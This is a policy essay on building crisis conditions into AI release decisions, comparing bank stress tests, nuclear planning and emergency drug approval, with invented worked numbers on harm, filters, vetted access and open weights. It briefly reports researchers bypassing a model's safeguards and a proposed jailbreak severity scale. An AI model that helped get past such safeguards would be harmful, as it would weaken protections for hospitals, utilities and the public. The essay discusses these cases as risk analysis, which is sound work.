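A recession damages the bank being assessed, and an earthquake damages the reactor, but a blackout leaves an AI model unchanged and makes hospitals and water utilities more vulnerable. An AI developer can change its model and safeguards, and perhaps pay for some public defences, but it cannot make a hospital buy a generator in the way that the Fed can make a bank hold more capital. Much of what determines the harm is therefore outside the developer's control.

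Banks and nuclear plants also have far better data on past failures than AI developers do. The Fed can use past defaults to estimate that banks would lose 17.1% of their credit-card lending in the 2026 scenario but only 1.5% of their main US mortgage lending. Nuclear operators have tested diesel generators for decades. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that AI has no comparable history, and that engineers cannot divide a modern model into parts with known failure rates. They recommend estimating risk in broad bands, such as powers of ten, rather than as precise probabilities.

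This gap is smaller for the societal half of an AI assessment, because hospitals record deaths and grid operators record how long power cuts last. Even good records have limits, though. TEPCO estimated that a tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi would reach about six metres, and the one in 2011 was more than twice as high.

Banks and AI developers also differ in who chooses the bad conditions. The Fed writes the recession scenario and runs the stress-test models itself, so a bank cannot pick a mild scenario. AI developers mostly decide which threats to consider and how much risk is acceptable. If a developer also chose its own crisis, it would have a reason to choose one under which its AI model could pass the assessment. The ECB's reverse test suggests a compromise, in which a regulator sets the size of the loss and each company, which knows its own business best, has to find what could cause it.

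Attackers can choose when to strike, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. If a generator is out of service for repairs 1% of the time, an earthquake has a 1% chance of striking during repairs, but a saboteur who knows the repair schedule can time an attack for when it is being repaired. Banks face a similar problem because depositors rush to withdraw their money when a bank looks weak. Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

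Nuclear regulators plan for sabotage separately from other disasters. They specify the numbers, weapons and skills of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, without estimating how likely such an attack is, and test the guards with mock assaults. Under the industry's guidance for FLEX, planners may assume that nobody attacks the plant during a disaster. The nuclear industry and its regulators have therefore prepared carefully for both dangers but mostly left out their combination, while an AI assessment would have to consider an attack during a crisis.

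### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Insurers have some practice at estimating losses from attacks for which they have little data. The US government has supported terrorism insurance since 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led many insurers to stop offering it. It also requires insurers to estimate what they would lose in hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

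Such an exercise could produce estimates of severity from insurers, which have a financial reason to get them right. The government would choose the scenario, and could ask what the same cyberattack would cost in an ordinary week and in the second week of a blackout. The estimates would not cover how likely either attack was. They would also leave out much of the harm, because insurers count only the losses they would have to pay for, and many of the people worst affected by a crisis have no insurance.

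## What is lost if a capable model is withheld in an emergency

In a stress test, regulators look only at the damage a crisis could do, but a developer deciding whether to release an AI model also has to consider whom the model could help. A crisis can make experts scarce, which makes attacks more harmful but can also make the model's help more valuable.

Suppose an unfamiliar alarm goes off at a water utility. In an ordinary week, the engineer on duty can phone the company that built the control system, so an AI model saves her an hour at most. On the tenth day of a blackout, she cannot reach the company and is covering for two colleagues. A model that correctly explained the alarm might then help her keep the water running.

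Withholding the model also wouldn't disarm attackers who already use open models, while hospitals and utilities would probably obey the restriction. The harm from withholding is easy to overlook. Investigators can sometimes trace an attack to a model that helped the attacker, but nobody records that a patient died because a nurse had no model to consult. A developer that counts only the deaths traced to a model's use will withhold too often.

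The argument for releasing a capable model in an emergency assumes that people can still use it. A utility engineer trying to end a blackout needs electricity and a connection to the developer's servers, and the blackout may have cut off both. The case for release is therefore stronger in a pandemic, which leaves the power and the internet mostly intact, than in a long blackout. With open weights, a utility that had a powerful enough computer could run a model on power from its own generator, but the developer could never take the weights back.

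### A day's more warning of hurricanes

Some of the best measurements of AI's benefits in emergencies come from weather forecasting. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, in the 2026 season up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. It was only about as accurate as the official forecasts in predicting storm strength. For Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii in September, the model's errors were smaller overall, but its predictions changed much more from one forecast to the next than the official ones, which matters when deciding whether to evacuate an island.

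The model gives about a day more warning on average, since its three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in 50 years. That is about 14,000 a year, which is also Righetti's estimate of yearly deaths from lone-wolf bioterrorism with AI help. If the extra warning prevented a tenth of the cyclone deaths, it would save 1,400 lives a year, but that share is a guess. The true number depends on whether people have phones to receive the warning and roads to leave by.

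DeepMind trained its specialised hurricane model on atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. The model can't help anyone write malware or grow a pathogen. A developer could withhold every frontier model without losing any of the hurricane model's benefits.

Forecasters also had time to learn how to use such systems. According to the National Weather Service, the Hurricane Center tested AI models thoroughly before using them in operational decisions and treated 2025 as an experimental season. Staff who first saw a model in the middle of an emergency would have known much less about when to distrust it.

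### Two months' head start on the PHP flaws

The PHP flaws make a better case for general-purpose models. PHP's developers had known about one of the two since 2024, but work on a fix kept stalling, partly because they knew of no way for an attacker to use the flaw to run code on a server. After the security firm Calif reported the danger on 11 August 2026, the developers made fixing it their top priority, as Greig (2026) recounts in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

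Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI funded. Constantin (2026) adds in *PHP2Shell* that Google's security firm Wiz later found both flaws independently, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with PHP's maintainers and security companies to prepare the fixes.

The first known attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. That was 67 days after Calif's report and four days before the fixes. By 26 October, one laboratory's decoys had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

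Few of the attempts are known to have succeeded. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (2026) reported that more than 22 million exposed systems were potentially vulnerable, but that by 30 October attackers had taken over some firewalls and no WordPress sites. In late November, Arghire's *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls* (2026) reported that a China-linked group had hit 25 servers in AI-assisted attacks.

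AI deserves only part of the credit. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, also credits luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit, and the early delivery of fixes to large hosting companies. Calif considered its knowledge of PHP's history more important than the model. Calif used only generally available models, which attackers could also have used. Whittaker thinks some skilled attackers stole details of the flaws or found the flaws independently.

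The case is good evidence that frontier models can give defenders a head start, but weaker evidence for releasing them to everyone, since OpenAI could have given the auditors private access.

Finding a flaw also helps only if someone fixes it. According to Greig, the security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never be fixed. That share would presumably be higher in a war or a long blackout, and publishing a flaw might then help attackers more than defenders.

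### Outbreak alerts and vaccine design

The evidence from COVID-19 is more modest. On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, a system at Boston Children's Hospital that scans online news for signs of disease, sent an automated alert about pneumonia in Wuhan and rated its seriousness three out of five. About half an hour later, ProMED, a service run by human experts, sent a more detailed alert.

Moderna and US government scientists settled on the design of their COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020. US regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, and testing and manufacturing took up most of that time. An AI model that designed the vaccine instantly would therefore have saved two days at most. But the scientists were building on years of research into related coronaviruses, so AI might save far more time with an unfamiliar virus.

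South Korea approved another COVID-19 vaccine in June 2022, based on a protein particle that researchers at the University of Washington had designed with specialised protein-design software. HealthMap is also a specialised system. Of these examples, only the PHP audits relied on a frontier model.

### Emergency use authorisation

Drug regulators have long known that people can die while evidence is gathered. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a medicine only if there is "substantial evidence" that it works, usually from large controlled trials. Under a 2004 law, the FDA can accept less evidence once the health secretary has declared that an emergency justifies doing so. It must reasonably believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. There must also be no adequate, approved and available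 alternative.

The FDA authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020 and fully approved it the following August. More than 300,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in between, and many more would probably have died if the FDA had waited. But it had also authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some COVID-19 patients in March 2020, and it withdrew that authorisation in June after trials suggested the drug did not help.

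This is a precedent for loosening standards in a crisis. By analogy, a developer might release a model after one week of safety tests instead of four if people urgently needed it. Assuming a crisis in a risk assessment, however, usually makes standards stricter.

The precedent gives only limited support for release, though. The FDA accepts weaker evidence in an emergency, but still requires the benefits to outweigh the risks. It authorises a product for a stated use, often in a stated group of patients, while a model released to the public has too many uses to list. Its requirement that no adequate alternative be available would also exclude some arguments for release. For example, a developer could not cite hurricane forecasting, because a specialised system already does it.

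The biggest difference between releasing a medicine and releasing an AI model in an emergency is who bears the risk. A medicine's side effects fall mainly on the patient, who can refuse it, while an AI-assisted attack harms people who had no chance to refuse the risk.

### Weighing benefit against harm

Suppose a model would cause 100 deaths a year on average and prevent 110, so it is barely worth releasing. A crisis could multiply the harm by 2.5, as in the bioterrorism example, and the benefit by 4. It could instead multiply the harm by 4 and the benefit by 2.5. All the numbers in the table are invented.

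| | Ordinary times | Benefit × 4, harm × 2.5 | Benefit × 2.5, harm × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths the model prevents | 110 | 440 | 275 |
| Deaths the model causes | 100 | 250 | 400 |
| Net lives saved by public release | 10 | 190 | −125 |

The crisis makes the model clearly worth releasing in one case and clearly not in the other. Whether to release it depends only on the ratio of the two multipliers. If both were 4, the model would still be only barely worth releasing, although many more lives would depend on the decision.

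The harm multiplier depends on the attack. It is about 1.6 for bioterrorism, if crowded hospitals raise deaths only as much as they did in the US during COVID-19, and 100 for each attempted attack on the water utility. A benefit multiplier of 4 would easily outweigh the first figure but fall far short of the second.

A developer could estimate the benefit multiplier with the kind of trial it already uses to measure dangerous uplift. Water engineers, half of them with access to the model, could work through simulations of an ordinary fault and a blackout. If the model raised their success rate from 80% to 90% for the ordinary fault and from 30% to 70% in the blackout, the gain would be four times as large in the blackout. The developer would also need to estimate how many people the engineers' success would protect and how often the model would be reachable. It would have to compare the model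 with the best tool the engineers would otherwise have, as it does for attackers.

Anthropic writes in the summary of its February risk report that its development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The benefit it names there is staying in a position to do potentially beneficial things. That may be a good reason to keep operating, but it isn't a number that an assessor could adjust for a crisis.

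Even if the estimates were accurate, some people would reject the comparison. The 110 lives saved might be spread over thousands of small emergencies, while the 100 deaths might be the average from a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. A regulator could reasonably refuse to take that chance even if the model saved more lives on average.

### Access for vetted users

A developer can also give a model to vetted hospitals and defenders while keeping the public version restricted. Suppose vetted users would produce 60% of the benefit and 5% of the harm. Serving only them would save a net 252 lives in the crisis that favours release and 145 in the other, more than public release would save in either.

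In the crisis that favours release, extending access from vetted users to everyone would prevent another 176 deaths but cause about 238. Public release would be the better choice only if vetted users produced less than about 46% of the benefit.

AI companies expanded programmes of this kind in 2026, mainly for cybersecurity. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February and committed $10 million in credits for defensive work. Vetted users get more capable and permissive models, but they still may not create malware or test systems without permission. According to TechInformed, OpenAI planned in April to extend the programme to federal, state and local governments and to smaller infrastructure providers. OpenAI also gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to US and British government evaluators so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

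Anthropic's Project Glasswing is narrower. It gives the company's Mythos model to large technology companies, security vendors and maintainers of critical software, according to *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A June 2026 US executive order directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including frontier models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

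Those smaller organisations are the hardest to help. IAPS reports that many defenders, especially in critical infrastructure, lack the money, expertise or incentives to use AI, or don't trust it. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources, but a subsidy does not give a small utility a security engineer. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that in August OpenAI also supplied its models to security companies, which can build them into products their customers already use.

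Vetting also takes time. Anthropic, for example, manually vets the users it exempts from its filters on biology and chemistry. An overstretched utility is unlikely to complete an application during a blackout, so it would need to get the developer's approval and have its staff practise with the model before the crisis.

Trusted groups can also leak. According to the PHP Foundation, which supports the development of the PHP language, Calif mistakenly published a video that revealed details of the flaws. The Foundation also accused another security company, Chainguard, of releasing the fix early, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting for it. Everyone involved was trying to help defenders. A programme with thousands of members would probably have more such accidents, and some members might sell their access.

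Vetted access also leaves out many of the people who respond to disasters. The American order would not help a clinic in Ituri, and developers cannot vet in advance the neighbours who carry out many of the first rescues. The case for a public release is stronger the more of the benefit comes from people like these.

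## Four ways to write a crisis into a safety framework

After deciding who may use a model, a developer must decide which conditions the case for release should cover. It could assume ordinary conditions and add a safety margin, average the risk over good and bad conditions, require the case to hold in named stress scenarios, or require a new assessment when a crisis begins. A hypothetical model shows how these four rules differ.

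The numbers in this example are invented. The model's developer estimates how many extra deaths a year the model would cause through misuse and will accept up to 100. The company can run the model on its own servers with standard filters, or with strict filters that stop more attackers but also refuse more harmless requests. It could also publish the weights, in which case attackers would remove the safeguards. A severe crisis, such as a pandemic, multiplies the deaths from misuse by four. Each year there is a 5% chance that a crisis begins, and it lasts about two years, so the world is in crisis roughly a tenth of the time.

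| Extra deaths a year | Ordinary conditions | Severe crisis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's servers, strict filters | 20 | 80 | 26 |
| Company's servers, standard filters | 40 | 160 | 52 |
| Open weights, no safeguards | 80 | 320 | 104 |

### Ordinary conditions with a safety margin

Under the simplest rule, the developer estimates the harm in ordinary conditions, as it does now, then multiplies it by a factor set in advance by its board or a regulator. With a factor of two, the estimate for the model with standard filters is 80 deaths, and the model passes. With a factor of three, the estimate is 120, and the developer has to use the strict filters. Nobody needs to forecast a crisis, and an auditor can check the calculation in minutes.

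A single margin has to cover every threat, but a crisis worsens some threats far more than others. In the earlier examples, a crisis multiplied the harm by about 1.6 for bioterrorism and by 100 for each attempted attack on the water utility. A margin of two would be enough for bioterrorism but not for the water utility, and a margin of 100 would rule out nearly every capable model. The developer could set a separate margin for each threat, but it would then need the evidence about crises that the margin was supposed to make unnecessary.

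A developer can also use up the margin on errors that have nothing to do with a crisis. Companies already allow for the possibility that tests understate a model's abilities. If the true figure for ordinary conditions is 80 deaths instead of 40, that error uses up a margin of two and leaves nothing for a crisis. To cover both understated abilities and a crisis, a framework needs a separate factor for each.

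Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a margin built into the filters instead of the estimate. The filters on Fable 5, a model the company released to the public in June 2026, deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch and knew it would frustrate users. Users have harmless requests blocked every day, whether or not there is a crisis.

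### Averaging by probability

To average risk across normal and crisis conditions, analysts estimate how often crises happen, how much worse an attack would be during one, and whether attackers prefer to strike during crises. For the imagined model with standard filters, the average is 52 deaths a year (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 160), and the developer releases the model.

A company that wants to release a model has a reason to say that crises are rare. In this example, a dispute over how rare they are would not matter, because the average is 46 if the world is in crisis 5% of the time and 76 if it is in crisis 30% of the time. Attackers' timing matters more. If three times as many of them strike during a crisis, the crisis figure rises to 480 and the average to 84. Analysts have records of past pandemics and power failures, but very little evidence about when attackers strike.

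The average stays within the limit until a crisis multiplies the harm by more than 16. A developer could therefore approve a model that would kill 600 people a year during a pandemic, because the years without a pandemic bring the average down to 96.

The broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend can hide the crisis. If one band runs from 10 to 100 deaths and the next from 100 to 1,000, the ordinary figure and the average fall in the lower band, and only the crisis figure falls in the higher one. A developer that reported only the band for the average would not show the crisis at all, unless it listed the crisis figure among its assumptions.

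### Stress scenarios

Under this rule, the developer may release the model only if the harm stays acceptable in each of a few specified crises. The imagined model fails with standard filters, at 160 deaths a year, and passes with strict ones, at 80, so the developer has to run strict filters all the time. That halves the average number of deaths, but users face extra refusals even during the nine tenths of the time when there is no crisis.

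The limit inside a scenario can differ from the everyday limit. A regulator might tolerate a rate of 200 deaths a year during a pandemic, and the standard filters would then pass. The choice of limit matters as much as the choice of crisis, so a framework has to state both.

Someone other than the developer should write the scenarios, as in bank stress tests. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups would work in repeated rounds but stay independent.

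Carpenter and colleagues start from a scenario that the US terrorism insurance programme sent to insurers in 2024. The programme asked what they would have to pay if a car bomb spread radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning, with the wind at a given speed. An AI scenario could specify just as precisely how long the power has been off, how many beds are free and how many engineers are at work.

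Adding scenarios produces more false alarms. Suppose rough estimates give a safe model a 10% chance of failing any one scenario by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the model has a 41% chance of failing at least one of five scenarios and an 88% chance with 20. Real estimates would share many of their errors, so the true figures would be lower, but a short list is still better. A regulator could begin with a pandemic, a long regional blackout and a war, and change the details every year so that developers cannot prepare for only one version.

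*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a less rigid method from climate and disaster planning, called robust decision making. Analysts test each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success, and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them. Strict filters might do worse than standard filters in a year without a crisis and still be the better choice overall. According to the paper, the method is largely untested for frontier AI.

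A minimum frequency would stop pessimists from adding misfortunes until no model passes. Suppose the rules allow only conditions that occur for at least one week per century on average. If a pandemic is under way 10% of the time and long blackouts take up one week in 1,000, the two would coincide by chance in one week in 10,000, or about one week every 190 years, so the rules would exclude the combination. If a pandemic doubled the chance of a blackout, they would coincide about one week every 96 years, and the combination would count. Anyone who wanted to add a misfortune would have to show that it is common or that the other misfortunes make it more likely.

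The minimum should apply to the background conditions, not to the attack, because an attacker can wait for those conditions to occur. Scenario writers should let the analysts estimate whether the attack would succeed. The analysts should then subtract the harm the same attack would do without the model, which leaves no added harm in a scenario where everyone would die anyway.

### Choosing a trigger

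With a trigger clause, the developer releases the model with standard filters and names in advance the events that will make it switch to strict ones. If it switches as soon as one occurs, the imagined model causes an average of 44 deaths a year (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80). That is more than with permanent strict filters, but users face the extra refusals only a tenth of the time. The developer has to pay people to watch for the events, keep the strict filters ready, and decide beforehand when to switch back.

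OpenAI already plans lighter evaluations when it has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. A war might count as such a change, but retesting the model would show the same abilities as before, so a trigger clause for crises has to require a new estimate of the harm those abilities could cause.

| Possible trigger | What it responds to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
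| WHO declares an international health emergency | An outbreak that could spread between countries | Can stay in force for years |
| Britain raises its terrorism threat level to "critical" | Intelligence that an attack is highly likely soon | Unrelated to whether hospitals and utilities are working |
| A North American grid operator declares its highest level of energy emergency | Too little electricity to meet demand | No warning of a sudden collapse |
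| A region's intensive-care units stay 95% full for two weeks | Measured strain on hospitals | Comes late, and many countries lack the data |

WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, weeks before northern Italy ran short of intensive-care beds, so its declaration would have given developers time to act. But in 2014 it declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. Britain's terrorism threat level reached "critical" four times between 2006 and 2017, for only a few days each time. The level would be more useful for predicting attempted attacks than for estimating how many people an attack would harm.

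The worry that some emergency is always in force is justified for several of the obvious triggers. WHO was still renewing its 2014 declaration on polio more than ten years later, and the United States has had at least one national emergency in force since 1979. A developer that tied strict filters to either would never switch them off, so its trigger clause would become a permanent stress scenario.

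Combining triggers helps. A WHO declaration could start a watch, and full hospitals could activate the strict filters. The filters could also lapse when occupancy falls, even if the declaration remains. Some conditions may never lift, though, and any that persist belong in the ordinary baseline rather than in a trigger. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life.

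Location is harder to deal with. A blackout weakens utilities in one region, but someone can attack them over the internet from anywhere, so strict filters for users in that region would do little. The developer would have to tighten the filters worldwide, although it could limit the change to the relevant subject, such as attacks on industrial control systems.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

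A government order can quickly make a hosted model unavailable. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

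The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, and government testers examined the filter. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the order.

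The worry that safeguards cannot be strengthened quickly is therefore partly right. A developer can switch a model off almost immediately, but Anthropic needed more than two weeks to improve a filter against one known technique. The new filter also flags more harmless programming requests, and CyberScoop reported that the change would probably make defensive security work harder.

If the developer of the imagined model took three weeks to tighten its filters, about five more people would die in a two-year pandemic than if it had acted at once (80 × 3/52). In a ten-day blackout, the new filters would be ready only after the power had come back. The developer can avoid this delay by building and testing the strict filters before release, then leaving them switched off until a crisis. It pays for them whether or not a crisis comes, and it has to keep updating them as attackers find new techniques.

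A flaw in a model's safeguards, not a pandemic or a war, prompted the June order. Anthropic's later plans come a little closer to a crisis trigger. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks (techniques that bypass a model's safeguards). If attackers were using a jailbreak to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic would start introducing countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. But the four proposed criteria cover only how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak would therefore get the same score ten days into a blackout as in an ordinary week.

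### Governments and the power to restrict

The June order also shows how a government could misuse a crisis power. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls of this kind. Because the order targeted foreigners, a similar order during a pandemic would cut off hospitals abroad along with any attackers.

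On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also argues that voluntary testing had become compulsory approval. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based". Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government's rules for reviewing models were still secret in October.

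The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. It still accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models. The government would have to disclose each use, courts could review it, and Congress could overturn it. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, though it has an interest in how that process would treat its own models.

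A trigger clause can limit abuse by fixing in advance what each event permits. A body outside the government, such as the WHO, could declare the event. The developer would then have a few days to publish a new assessment, and any restriction would end after 30 days unless someone renewed it and gave reasons. These limits would make it harder to present an arbitrary order as routine use of a safety rule, though a government could still use other legal powers, as the Commerce Department did in June.

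Developers could abuse the clause too. A company that loses money whenever it tightens its filters has a reason to choose triggers that rarely occur or to declare a crisis over too early. Triggers based on measurements, such as hospital occupancy, leave less room for such abuse.

### Open weights and a 40% chance of crisis

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because people used it through servers that the company or its partners controlled. A developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights, as Khawam (2026) emphasises in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. It therefore could not use a trigger clause to restrict an open model after release.

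The developer therefore has to judge an open model by all the conditions it will meet while people can still use it. If a severe crisis has a 5% chance of beginning in any year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in ten years is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Over 20 years, the chance of a crisis is 64%. A developer that plans only for ordinary conditions may be right about next year, but it runs a large risk of being wrong at some point in the next decade.

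With open weights, the imagined model would cause 80 deaths a year in ordinary conditions, which is within the limit of 100, but it fails every test that accounts for a crisis. A margin of two brings the figure to 160, the average over good and bad times is 104, and the rate during a crisis is 320. The average is only slightly over the limit, so a lower estimate of how often crises happen would bring it within the limit. No plausible adjustment would make the model pass a stress scenario with a limit of 100.

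Ten years may be too long a period for assessing one model. Attackers will probably move to a better model within two years, and the chance that a crisis begins in that time is only about 10%. But if that model is also open, the public is still exposed when the crisis comes. The shorter period therefore suits an assessment of one release but not of the industry as a whole.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that small teams with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove many safeguards, but that unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from the model itself, is harder to undo. If unlearning halved the harm from the imagined open model, its average would fall to 52 and it would pass, although the rate in a crisis would still be 160. A developer could also run the model on its own servers first and publish the weights once defenders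 have had time to prepare.

### Buying time to adapt

In April 2026, Anthropic decided who could use a new model based on the state of the outside world. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it only to the partners in Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

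The public got Fable 5 nine weeks later. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes plans to give many more organisations access to such abilities for specific defensive tasks, and expresses hope for "a permanent advantage for defenders". A framework could make such a release depend on a measure of readiness, such as the share of hospitals and utilities that have installed the fixes. The decision would then take account of the condition of society without anyone having to declare a crisis.

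The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls such a period an adaptation buffer, meaning the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its arrival in models that anyone can get. Toner argues that a permanent ban on access would fail, because the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly and enforcing the ban would require ever more intrusive surveillance. She argues that society should instead use the buffer to prepare, for example by training infrastructure operators, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and planning for recovery from a large cyberattack. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

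A crisis shortens the time available to prepare for a new model's capabilities. Suppose utilities need six months to prepare for the model's hacking skills, and equally capable models become freely available after eight. The utilities would normally finish two months early, but if a war took their engineers away for three months, they would finish a month late. Toner is not optimistic about society's chances of coping if several new threats arrive within a few years alongside economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil.

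A staged release could allow for a crisis by excluding months of crisis from the waiting period. The developer would widen access after defenders had worked for six normal months. The rule would lose most of its value as soon as someone else released an equivalent model.

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing how widely people can use it. Society can make harmful use harder or less attractive (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). For cyberattacks on infrastructure, their examples are international agreements to prosecute attackers, better tools for finding and fixing flaws, and backup power for hospitals. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and checking whether those responses worked.

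Remedies matter most when an assessment assumes a crisis, because they directly reduce how much worse the crisis makes an attack. If spare generators, hospital beds and water tankers cut the multiplier for the imagined model from four to two, the rate during a crisis would fall from 160 deaths a year to 80. Strict filters achieve the same reduction, but spare equipment causes no refusals and also helps against attacks that use open models or no AI. However, the developer does not run the hospitals, so it should count only equipment that has already been bought.

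Adaptation will also be uneven. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations* argues that most developing countries will lack the institutions to adapt to powerful, unsecured AI systems by 2030, so stronger defences in the countries that build the models do not justify careless releases. A readiness measure based on American and European hospitals would not show this gap.

### When similar models are freely available

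A developer might object that its caution achieves little if attackers can use someone else's model. The June withdrawal of Fable 5 supports this objection. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. On that evidence, the withdrawal barely hindered attackers, while all of Fable 5's users lost access.

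The buffer may also be short. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* estimates that publicly available abilities trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most, and concludes that investing in resilience is the urgent priority. Governments may not be able to lengthen the buffer much. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the US government little room to regulate open weights.

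But the strength of this objection depends on how capable the substitute is. In the water utility example, a free model might raise an attack's chance of success from 2% to 4% in an ordinary week, and the developer's new model might raise it to 5%. The new model would then add 0.1 people harmed per attempt (1% of 10). During the blackout, the free model might raise the chance to 8% and the new model to 10%, so the new model would add ten people harmed per attempt (2% of 500). The free model greatly reduces the new model's contribution in both cases, but that contribution is still 100 times as large in the crisis.

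A common rule would weaken the objection further. If a regulator set the same stress scenarios for every AI developer it oversees, as the Federal Reserve does for banks, none of them would lose business to another that had chosen milder scenarios. Even without such a rule, a developer can protect people during the months before others release comparable models. If a free equivalent of the imagined model appeared six months into a pandemic, strict filters would have prevented about 40 deaths by then. After that, the filters would prevent few or no deaths but still block harmless requests, so the developer would have good reason to relax them.
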